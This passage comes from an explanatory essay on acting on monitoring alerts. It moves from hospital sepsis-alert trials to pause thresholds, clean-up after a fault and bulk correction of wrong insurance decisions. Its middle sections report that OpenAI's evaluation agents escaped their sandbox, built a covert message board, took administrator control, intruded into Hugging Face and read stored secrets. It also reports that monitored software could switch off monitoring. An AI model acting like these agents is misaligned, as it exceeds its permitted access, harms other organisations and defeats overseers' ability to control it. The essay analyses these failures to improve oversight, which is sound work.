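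In another randomised trial, Kollef and colleagues sent deterioration alerts to a rapid-response team. According to Escobar and colleagues, patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die in hospital or need intensive care. This trial, too, was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a modest reduction in deaths.

### Saudi Arabia's trial without a dedicated team

In a large randomised trial called SCREEN, the software instead alerted the patient's own nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge the alert and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The hospitals trained ward staff in how to respond. The software sent an alert when a patient met at least two of three criteria, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

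Critical Care Reviews reports on a trial of 60,055 admissions in five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. All wards began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones in random order (a stepped-wedge design). After adjustment, the relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93), almost the same as at Kaiser. Taken at face value, this suggests that usual staff can do as well as a dedicated team.

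But unadjusted mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them, so the whole benefit depends on the adjustment. Adjusting made sense because wards had visible alerts later in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19 (11.8% compared with 5.2%) and more had weakened immune systems. Visible alerts could therefore have saved lives even though overall mortality stayed about the same. The estimated size of the benefit, though, depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the pandemic.

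The recorded changes in treatment also seem too small to explain the result. At a relative risk of 0.85, the wards with visible alerts, which had 937 deaths, would have had about 1,100 without the alerts, or roughly 165 more. Of the 4,299 patients who triggered an alert on those wards, about 330 more received fluids within 12 hours and about 370 more received new antibiotics, compared with patients who triggered silent alerts. To explain the result, the extra treatment would have had to save between a quarter and a half of the additional patients who received it, depending on how many received both. Closer observation may account for some of the difference, but the true reduction in deaths was probably smaller than 15%.

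Visible alerts may also have caused harm. More patients needed kidney replacement therapy such as dialysis (adjusted odds ratio 1.20), and more caught *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published paper for not discussing whether a statistically significant result was large enough to matter to patients.

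Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them, and doctors for 72%. Sending each alert to two people did not obviously cause the confusion about responsibility that may have affected the Houston imaging alerts. A nurse and a doctor have different jobs at the bedside, so it may be clearer who should do what. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that better communication between them after an alert may have contributed to the benefit.

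### Patients whose alerts get a prompt answer

If responders improve results, patients should do better when clinicians answer their alerts quickly than when they answer late. The main evidence comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University that asks clinicians to record whether they agree with it. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

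A 2022 study of TREWS covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment, mortality in the study was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. All these patients had an alert, so the comparison comes closer than Kaiser's to measuring the effect of the response. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

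For example, suppose prompt confirmation of an alert has no effect on survival. One thousand patients have clear signs of sepsis, and 10% of them die. Clinicians confirm 80% of their alerts promptly. Another thousand have confusing signs, perhaps because they also have heart failure, and 20% of them die. Clinicians confirm only 40% of their alerts promptly. Of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 160 die (13.3%). Of the other 800, 140 die (17.5%). Prompt confirmation would seem to reduce mortality by about four percentage points, but only because more of the patients in that group had clear signs.

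The bias could also hide a real benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. The TREWS researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but the records may not include a doctor's impression of a patient or the number of emergencies on the ward that night.

The same weakness is more obvious in a 2026 trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*. It followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert, and clinicians could choose whether to act on it. The trial compared the 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second.

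These percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 arrests. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had reviewed it, would presumably have counted as having no response. A few such cases could account for much of the difference, even if the reviews had no effect.

### What a fair test of responders would look like

None of these studies changed only who answered the alert:

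| Study | What differed between the groups | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Live alerts, remote nurses, rapid-response arrangements, treatment procedures and training | The risk model that identified patients |
| US teaching hospital | Whether anyone received the alert | The algorithm, the crisis nurses and the staff's training |
| SCREEN, Saudi Arabia | Whether staff saw the alert, the steps they were told to follow, and the stage of the pandemic | The algorithm |
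| TREWS | How quickly a clinician confirmed the alert, and whatever made that clinician quick or slow | The algorithm and the live alert |

This problem is common in research on hospital alerts. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found 22 studies, only one of them randomised. In 11 of the 17 studies in *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, where staff looked for sepsis by hand, hospitals introduced the screening together with another change, such as a new treatment protocol.

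Two more recent studies, both summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, seem to favour an organised response. Scott and colleagues made an alert for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, visible at different sites in random order. The share of patients who received early treatment hardly changed (39.0% and 38.9%). Gallo and colleagues studied a deterioration alert that required the nurse and doctor to meet about the patient. They compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly identical. The alert and meeting together reduced the share of patients who later needed more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points.

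The meeting may explain why the second alert worked and the first did not. But the studies covered different conditions and measured different outcomes, and Gallo and colleagues' result applies only to patients close to the threshold.

A trial to settle whether assigned responders improve results would use one algorithm, one alert threshold and one treatment procedure throughout. It would randomly assign wards to send alerts either to their usual staff or to a named responder with a time limit and a backup. If the responder is an extra experienced nurse, however, that nurse may help patients even without alerts. Researchers could measure this effect by adding two groups without alerts, one with the extra nurse and one without. If the nurse lowered the death rate by one percentage point without alerts and by three with them, answering alerts would account for two of the three points.

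Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of patients with an alert die under usual care, researchers would need about 2,600 such patients in each of the two alert groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 17%, even if they could randomise patients individually. If the responder accounted for half of that fall, they would need about 10,800 in each group. Randomising whole wards would raise both numbers, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results. Kaiser's study included almost 44,000 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, so a large health system could run this trial, but a single hospital could not.

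Smaller trials can test parts of the response by measuring what staff do instead of how many patients die. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* describes a Mayo Clinic trial that kept the sepsis algorithm fixed and randomized how each alert reached clinicians. Leisman, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, switched between groups every seven days and paged clinicians when a patient was at risk of missing recommended care. The pages increased the care patients received, but the trial was too small to show whether they reduced deaths.

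### From patients to AI systems

The hospital evidence makes it plausible that an organised response to alerts saves lives, but it does not establish how much of the benefit comes from naming a responder. It shows more securely that a responder can help only if the alert contains something staff don't already know and the responder has a remedy that works and that colleagues will accept. The insurer from the earlier sections meets both conditions for an ordinary wrong refusal, because nobody has noticed the mistake and a claims handler can decide the claim again.

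The insurer could also run the missing trial much more cheaply than a hospital. It could randomly send each alert either to a named claims handler with a time limit or to a shared queue. Both groups would have equally skilled staff and the same number of hours, and the insurer would count how many wrong decisions each corrected within a day. If the shared queue corrected 80% and the named handlers 90%, about 400 true alerts would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The insurer's original judge raises 160 true alerts a day, so collecting 400 would take less than three days.

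Hospitals are a poor guide to rare emergencies, which are also harder to study in this way. Kaiser's software predicts 12 hours ahead and its alerts do not require an immediate response, so a remote nurse, a rapid-response nurse and a doctor have time to review the case in turn. In 12 hours, the insurer's AI system would decide 1,200 storm-damage claims. Having three people review in turn would suit the insurer's ordinary queue, but it would be too slow for a fault that affects every claim.

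A rapid-response nurse has also seen many patients with falling blood pressure and knows what usually helps. Someone paged about an AI agent may be looking at behaviour that nobody has seen before and that has no established remedy. The agent might also give a misleading account of what it has done, whereas a patient has no reason to conceal the problem. We should therefore expect people responding to AI alerts to take longer over unfamiliar cases and to get more of them wrong. However, an operator can often stop an AI system while people work out what is wrong with it, which a nurse cannot do with a patient.

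## Pausing the system while people investigate

A pause limits the harm an AI system can do while a responder checks whether an alert is real. It also stops useful work, so before the first alert goes out, the operator has to decide how much to pause and how much evidence to require.

### What to stop and who can order it

| What stops | Example | Who usually orders it | What the pause leaves running |
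|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A filter blocks a command that would delete files | Software, or a user whose approval it requests | The agent, which may try another route |
| One session | A monitor halts one customer's conversation with an agent | Software or the responder on duty | Other sessions with the same fault |
| One type of work | The insurer switches off its AI system for storm-damage claims | The responder, with authority agreed in advance | The same AI system in other work |
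| The whole system | A developer stops all training and use of a model | Senior managers | Anything the system has left on other computers |

OpenAI has used pauses that vary in scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a Codex mode in which a second model reviews commands that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. Diario TI reports that the monitor can pause a single conversation when outside customers use OpenAI's most capable models with tools.

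The company made a much larger pause in July, when it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped using its most advanced models in any research job that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one type at a time and decided which could resume. When nobody yet knows how far a fault extends, it makes sense to stop broadly and then resume what is safe.

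A small pause disrupts little work, so weak evidence can justify it, but it may leave part of the fault in place. For example, OpenAI's agents had left files where later agents could find them, and ending the earlier agents' sessions would not have removed those files. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used some of this material to regain administrator access to an internal service.

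The responder on duty needs the authority to order a pause large enough to contain the fault, but restarting can wait for someone more senior. At the insurer, a needless pause leaves some claims undecided until morning, while a mistaken restart sends out more wrong refusals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

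### The probability that justifies a pause

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a needless pause and *H* the harm that a timely pause would avoid. If the responder pauses, the operator loses *C* when the alert turns out to be false, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the responder lets the system run, the operator loses *H* when the alert turns out to be real, so the expected loss is *p* × *H*. Pausing is better when the second figure is larger, which happens when:

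*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

This is the same rule as the *C*/*H* used earlier for triage, except that *H* was then all the harm from a real fault and is now the harm avoided minus the cost of the pause. With the insurer's figures, *C* is $1,000 an hour and *H* is now $19,000, so the threshold is still 5%.

Now suppose that stopping a research test needlessly wastes $20,000 in computing and staff time, and that a timely pause would avoid $5 million of harm. The threshold is then 20,000 / 5,020,000, or about 0.4%, so the responder should pause even if there are nearly 250 false alerts for every real one. A harm of $5 million is plausible, because OpenAI's search for traces of its agents in other organisations' systems would cost that much in ten days at the reported rate.

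The threshold depends heavily on *H*, which is hard to estimate. If *H* were $500,000, the threshold would be 3.8%, and if it were $50 million, it would be 0.04%.

An operator can't reliably estimate *H* from its own records because the worst incidents are rare. Suppose that 99% of real alerts would lead to $50,000 of harm and 1% to $500 million, for an average of about $5 million. An operator that has had 50 real alerts has a 61% chance of never having seen a large one. It would then estimate *H* at $50,000 and set the threshold at 29%, about 70 times too high.

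*H* also changes during an incident, since it includes only the harm that a pause can still prevent. Stopping OpenAI's agents on 10 July could have prevented the whole intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion ended on 13 July, so stopping the agents on 19 July prevented none of it, but by 19 July they were doing new damage inside OpenAI.

The operator pays for a needless pause, but much of the harm from a late one may fall on customers or other companies. If an operator counts only its own $500,000 share of a $5 million harm, it will wait to pause until an alert is 3.8% likely to be real, when it should have paused at 0.4%.

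*C* is uncertain too, although an operator can usually measure it. It depends mainly on how long the pause lasts and how easily work can resume. A responder who can stop a job for 20 minutes and continue from the same point needs less evidence than one who can only end the job and lose several days of computing.

With a threshold as low as 0.4%, almost any alert from a usable monitor would justify a pause. Investigating first makes sense only if the responder can rule out a real problem before much harm occurs. This is a reason to give the responder a short deadline and require a pause when it expires.

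### If nobody answers

The default action can also be chosen by comparing costs. Suppose an operator's monitor sends 20 severe pages a year, two of them real, and 1% of pages reach nobody despite a backup responder. With the same *C* and *H*, continuing by default would cost an average of $100,000 a year, since each of the two real incidents has a 1% chance of going unanswered. Stopping by default would cost an average of only $3,600 a year, because needless pauses would be rare.

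The operator must also define what counts as a response to an alert. According to the technical report, OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short period. The automatic pause mentioned earlier is stricter, because it takes effect unless someone rules out the alert. If a responder acknowledged the page and then fell asleep, the work would continue under the first design but stop under the second.

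Pausing the system is a poor default when people depend on the service and nobody is ready to take over. If the insurer's system stopped deciding storm-damage claims overnight, customers would wait a few hours longer, but if a hospital's monitoring software stopped, staff might not notice that a patient was getting worse.

### OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI received several warnings and stopped the tests once before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They ran with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full abilities. Their environment was supposed to have no internet access, and they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied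 software packages.

Around 26 May, during earlier work with agents, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in Artifactory. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July.

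That evening, their heavy use crashed Artifactory. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken control of the service. This time they took it offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. Responders had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

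At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness in the same service. By that afternoon they had a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the research model had been in training while agents were using the first board. OpenAI had repaired the service without changing how the model behaved.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one small part of its systems to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

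The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved its assigned challenge. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the company's servers.

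On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all new runs of the test, began cleaning up and worked out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the family still running and shut it down. Pausing the whole model took ten days from the first alert, partly because somebody had to find every copy.

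### Three separate failures

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The alerts in June and July came from security tools and a service outage. Those sources could show strange network activity, but the reasoning showed what the agents meant to do. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope".

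Switching monitors on everywhere might not have been enough either. METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's earlier monitoring also found that the monitored software controlled settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents, according to Diario TI. METR first reported that OpenAI had fixed every weakness, then corrected this on 29 October because one fix was unfinished. The test was a pilot, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential.

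The second failure was an error of judgement. On 27 June, people investigated an alert and correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. Their decision is easier to understand because ExploitGym asks agents to behave like hackers, so some suspicious activity was normal. They probably underestimated *H* by treating the agents' behaviour as a curiosity inside a test network. The agents had already left the boundaries of their task, and stopping one evaluation would have caused little disruption.

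The third failure was that important information did not reach the people making decisions. The team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were not aware at that time of the board or of the significance of the agents' messages. On 5 July they knew about a crashed service and a security flaw, and they had both problems fixed.

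The last of these three failures may have done the most harm. On 5 July OpenAI had already accepted the disruption of pausing the tests. Keeping them off for another week would have delayed some research, but anyone who had connected the May, June and July observations would have had a strong reason to do it. Better monitors would have produced more alerts, but the June responders already had one and advised against stopping.

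In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that releasing a system in stages can work if developers use each problem to find its underlying cause, but that patching one symptom after another eventually leads to disaster. He was discussing OpenAI's decision to withdraw a model from internal use for further testing, which he welcomed. The restart on 7 July more closely resembles the symptom-patching he criticised.

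### The 30-minute rule

The timetable OpenAI announced in August allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert. If the alert is critical, responders have another 30 minutes to show that it is false or pause the activity. Critical alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and the responders can end the experiments themselves.

Under the new rule, the responders would need a reason to let the run continue, instead of needing a reason to stop it as they did in June. This is closer to what a threshold of 0.4% requires.

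The rule could still have failed in June, depending on what OpenAI means by a false alert. The responders had found that the activity came from an authorised hacking test, so someone could reasonably have closed the alert as false. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would have qualified for escalation whatever test the agents were taking, so the list may be more useful than the deadline.

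On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But the responders only later connected the alert to ExploitGym, so at 12:33 they may not have known what to pause. They could have stopped every job with access to Artifactory, but that would have been much more disruptive. OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt jobs by the type of work, agent or evaluation, which should make a targeted pause possible sooner.

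The total delay can also exceed an hour, since it is counted only from when the monitor detects something. Even with the half-hourly checks that OpenAI is moving towards, 30 minutes could pass before a check, another 30 before the alert and 30 more before the pause, so an agent could work for an hour and a half after its first harmful action. At the insurer, 150 more storm-damage decisions would go out in that time.

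OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools and involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it extended this requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a lot of computing power, and it achieves little if an alert then waits for someone to read it.

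Paging has fallen short of the original plan. In August, the technical report described round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts. By late October, only frontier training had it, and most other alerts waited for office hours. The Hugging Face attack came from evaluations, and the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend. If a misalignment monitor flagged a similar evaluation on a Saturday, the alert might wait until Monday unless a security tool also detected the problem.

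Some flags lead to slower decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks flags during a training run to see whether a kind of misbehaviour is becoming more common, which helps it decide whether to continue or modify the run. OpenAI also plans thresholds for choosing between immediate containment, a correction during training and a correction before the next run. A model that increasingly cheats on its exercises may need different training, but nobody has to respond immediately.

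By November, OpenAI had also introduced scheduled stops. According to OpenAI, a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The model stays at its current stage unless someone approves the move. The reviews do not help with a fault that appears between stages, which still requires an alert and someone to respond to it.

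### The September incident and the July replay

The new procedure was tested by a real incident in September, when the model in training mentioned earlier got onto the internet, this time through a faulty network setting. A person began reviewing the evidence within 18 minutes. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment, according to Diario TI.

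This was a clear improvement on July, when the agents had internet access for more than three days before they first extracted information from Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not connect the two companies' incidents until a week after the intrusion ended. However, the response times measure different things: September's 18 minutes ran from the escape to the start of a review, while the five and a half hours on 19 July ran from an alert to the first stops. The September model was also in frontier training, which has round-the-clock paging, so an evaluation or a Codex session would have been a harder test.

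OpenAI's replay of the July events is weaker evidence, because the company ran the replay itself and had the benefit of hindsight. The replayed alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, but that may still have been late. After the restart, the agents first reached the internet about 76 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. If the alert came only a little more than 30 hours before the breach, they had already been online for nearly two days. How serious that is depends on which event OpenAI counts as the escape, since the agents broke through several barriers between 8 and 10 July.

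Even a perfect replay could show only that an alert would have gone out, not whether anyone would have paused the tests. The June responders had answered that second question wrongly. An operator could test the whole process, from alert to pause, by staging an incident without warning the responders and timing how long they take to stop the work.

### Pausing for weeks

A pause can continue after the immediate danger has passed, while the operator repairs its safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had not previously paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

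OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was not the only reason for the new safeguards. It had also found that Astra, then unreleased, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on risks from advanced models, already committed it to pausing development if a model's abilities reached that level.

This kind of commitment helps because managers set the threshold before they know which product it will delay. Someone estimating *H* a month before a release has an incentive to estimate it low. But the company usually decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold, and it can rewrite the policy. OpenAI says the pause caused great cost and delay to its research, which suggests that the commitment had some effect in this case.

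### Whether software should order the stop

OpenAI's stated goal is for software to shut down severe incidents without waiting for a person. The main argument for this is speed. On 19 July, the agents read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, while people were still working out what it meant. At the rate Knight Capital lost money, waiting even three minutes for a person to start work would have cost $30 million. Software also applies the same threshold at every hour, while people can talk themselves into an innocent explanation.

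The main argument against pausing jobs automatically is the cost of false stops. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 research jobs a day and wrongly raises a severe alert about one in 1,000. Stopping every flagged job automatically would interrupt ten healthy ones a day. If each needless pause costs $20,000, that is $200,000 a day, and the operator would have to prevent a $5 million incident every 25 days to break even. If a person could rule out most of the false alerts in a few minutes, the operator would save nearly all of that money.

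The comparison changes if waiting for a person is expensive. In the earlier example of 20 severe pages a year, two of them real, stopping automatically on every page would cost $360,000 a year in needless pauses. That would be worthwhile if waiting for a person added more than $180,000 to the harm from each real incident. Knight lost that much in about a second. At the insurer, a half-hour delay means about 50 more wrong refusals, and correcting them all would cost $10,000.

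When work can be interrupted with little loss, it can make sense to let software pause a session even if false alarms are too frequent to justify waking a person. OpenAI has switched off paging for internal Codex use because there are too many false alarms. A false page at 3 a.m. deprives someone of sleep, but a false pause in an unattended coding session might waste only a few minutes of computing if the session can resume. Anthropic's auto mode already does something similar when it returns to asking the user after several blocked actions.

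Automatic stops are most dangerous in services that people rely on. Waiting for a person is a sensible default for one car with an unusual problem, but when many of Waymo's cars did it at once during the San Francisco power cut, they blocked streets that emergency vehicles might have needed. Suppose that a needless pause of an essential service would do harm equivalent to $2 million and a timely one would avoid $5 million. Software that paused the service when the probability of a real problem was below about 29% would then do more harm than good on average.

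An automatic stop may also interrupt a task halfway. If the insurer's system has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, for example, someone may later pay the customer twice. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the system finish or cancel the current step before it stops. An outsider who learns what triggers a stop could also cause one deliberately to shut the service down. Limiting each automatic stop to one session would contain the damage, although a coordinated group of agents could then continue in other sessions.

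The case for automatic stopping is strongest in research tests like ExploitGym. No customers need the results that day, the agents can do harm quickly, and a false stop mostly wastes computing time. In an essential service, it is safer for software to limit what the AI system can do and call for a person, with staff ready to take over if the system has to stop.

Stopping the system when a monitor fails is easier to automate than stopping it for suspicious behaviour, because software can detect a missing signal without interpreting it. The joint practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend shutdown policies for both. A rule that covers only outages would not have stopped the July tests, because their monitors had never been on. To prevent that, the software that launches a job has to wait until a monitor is running.

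## Reversing decisions already made

The number of decisions an operator has to correct after a pause depends largely on how long the fault lasted:

wrong decisions = decisions per hour × error rate × hours until the system stops

Suppose a bad update makes 6% of an insurer's storm-damage decisions wrong, and the system makes 100 decisions an hour. If the insurer stops the system after an hour, it has six mistakes to correct. If the fault begins at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody acts on the alert until 8 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later, the insurer has 360. At $200 per correction, the cost rises from $1,200 to $72,000.

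Finding the mistakes takes work beyond reversing them. The system decided 6,000 storm-damage claims over the weekend, and the records don't show which 360 were wrong. Rereading all 6,000 at six minutes each would take 600 hours.

The formula works for systems that make many similar decisions. It is less useful for an agent, because deleting one database can do more harm than sending a thousand badly worded emails.

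### What an operator can and cannot undo

An operator can sometimes restore an earlier state. If an agent deletes a database, a backup from the previous night will recover most of it. But restoring a backup erases everything recorded since. If the insurer restored Friday evening's claims database, it would erase 35,640 other decisions, nearly all of them correct, along with the 360 wrong ones, and the customers would still have their refusal letters.

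Once a decision has had effects outside the operator's own systems, the operator usually corrects it with a second action, such as refunding a wrong charge or paying a claim that was wrongly refused. This rarely leaves people exactly where they would have been without the mistake. If a customer had to borrow money to repair a roof because an insurer wrongly refused the claim, a late payment still leaves the customer out of pocket unless the insurer also covers the interest.

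Some effects are permanent. An operator can delete private data that an agent has published, but not the copies that strangers have already downloaded. A health insurer can approve a scan it wrongly refused, but by then the patient's cancer may have spread. In such cases, the operator can only limit further harm and pay compensation.

### OpenAI's clean-up of 20 July 2026

OpenAI had to deal with all of these effects after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing what the agents had built inside OpenAI's own systems. They shut down six pods (groups of programs running on a server cluster) that the model had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as a message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts.

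Agents had obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Anyone with that key could create new credentials without an account, so removing the accounts would not have been enough. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the servers it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

Rebuilding is slower than deleting known items, but it can also remove items responders missed. If they had a 95% chance of finding each of the 28 pods and accounts, they would have had a 24% chance of finding them all.

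For some of the agents' changes, it was important to find out whether they had already had an effect. One agent had replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with its own version, which other jobs could have loaded and run. OpenAI found no evidence that any had, but that finding is only as reliable as the company's records of what each job loaded.

Other effects were beyond OpenAI's control. The agents had stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account on another company's platform, so OpenAI had to preserve those files as evidence and have them removed from public view. Some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them before OpenAI contacted it. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the repairs.

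Replacing a stolen credential prevents further use of the old one, but does not recover anything already taken. For example, one agent had copied rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one.

### What to have in place beforehand

An operator can reliably reverse decisions only if it has logged every decision with the information the system had at the time. Without that information, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the system misjudged a claim or the customer sent the decisive photograph a week after the decision. For agents, OpenAI advises its customers to keep request and response identifiers and records of the tools the agent used.

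The log should also record which version of the system made each decision, including its instructions and any policy wording it relied on. The insurer can then list every claim that the system decided while running the faulty update. Otherwise it has to infer the version from the date, which can be wrong if an update reached some servers before others, as happened at Knight Capital.

A hold period delays the effects of a decision to allow time to catch mistakes. If the insurer held refusal letters for 24 hours, 144 of the 360 wrong refusals would still be unsent on Monday morning, and it could cancel them before the customers learned of them. However, customers with correct refusals would wait a day longer for an answer. Approvals can go out immediately, since a customer with a damaged roof gains nothing from a delay.

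Finally, someone needs the authority to overturn decisions in bulk. A claims handler may be allowed to correct one refusal but not to commit the company to 360 payments. If the company hasn't decided in advance who can approve that, the corrections will wait while managers discuss the budget.

### Carrying out a look-back

A look-back is a review of every past decision that a fault could have affected. The first step is to establish when the fault started, which may be well before the first alert. The insurer suspects Friday's update, but it should also reread a sample of claims from the week before. If the error rate in that sample is the system's normal 1% to 2%, the update probably caused the fault. If it is 6%, the fault is older and the review has to go further back.

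The next step is to list every case the fault could have affected. Knowing what the fault does can shorten this list. Suppose the update causes only wrong refusals. The system normally refuses 20% of storm-damage claims, and with the wrong refusals added it would have refused about 26% over the weekend, or 1,560. Rereading those would take 156 hours, instead of 600 for all the weekend's claims. The insurer should still check a sample of the approvals, in case it has misunderstood the fault.

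Later decisions may also need correcting. If the system treats a past refusal as a sign of risk, one wrong refusal could raise the customer's premium or count against their next claim. Correcting only the original decision would leave these effects in place.

People then decide the cases again without using the faulty system. They should be able to contact the customer, because the file may lack the fact that shows the decision was wrong. The insurer has to tell everyone whose decision changes and pay them without waiting for them to apply. It can add a standard sum for the delay and let customers with larger losses claim more.

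The last step is to check the look-back. A second reviewer could reread 150 of the roughly 1,200 refusals that the first reviewers upheld. If none of the 150 is wrong, then probably fewer than 2% of the 1,200 are, or about 24 refusals.

### Why flags and appeals miss most mistakes

Correcting only the claims that the judge flagged or that customers disputed would take less work but could leave mistakes uncorrected. At its usual detection rate of 80%, the judge would miss 72 of the 360 mistakes, and it would miss far more if it had the same fault as the claims system.

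Relying on appeals would miss most mistakes, because few people appeal. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many costly treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

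Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million were never appealed. If 11% of the unappealed denials were wrong, they would outnumber the denials that appeals corrected. At the insurer, an appeal rate of 11.5% would mean that about 41 of the 360 wrongly refused customers appealed.

Appealed cases are not a random sample of denials, so the success rate of about 80% cannot be applied to the denials that were not appealed, which would imply that nearly three million of them were wrong. Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The success rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, another large insurer, which suggests it depends heavily on how each company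 handles requests and appeals.

The figures also combine decisions made with and without AI, so they can't measure how often AI systems wrongly deny care. An insurer could estimate this by having people re-decide a random sample of its unappealed AI denials. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency had to review a very large number of past decisions after its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data as modern AI models do. But it made consequential decisions in bulk, so correcting them raised the same problems as correcting decisions made by AI.

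The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS worked. From October 2013, the system compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers had reported. People claimed benefits by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the system spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter, including the eight weeks on benefits.

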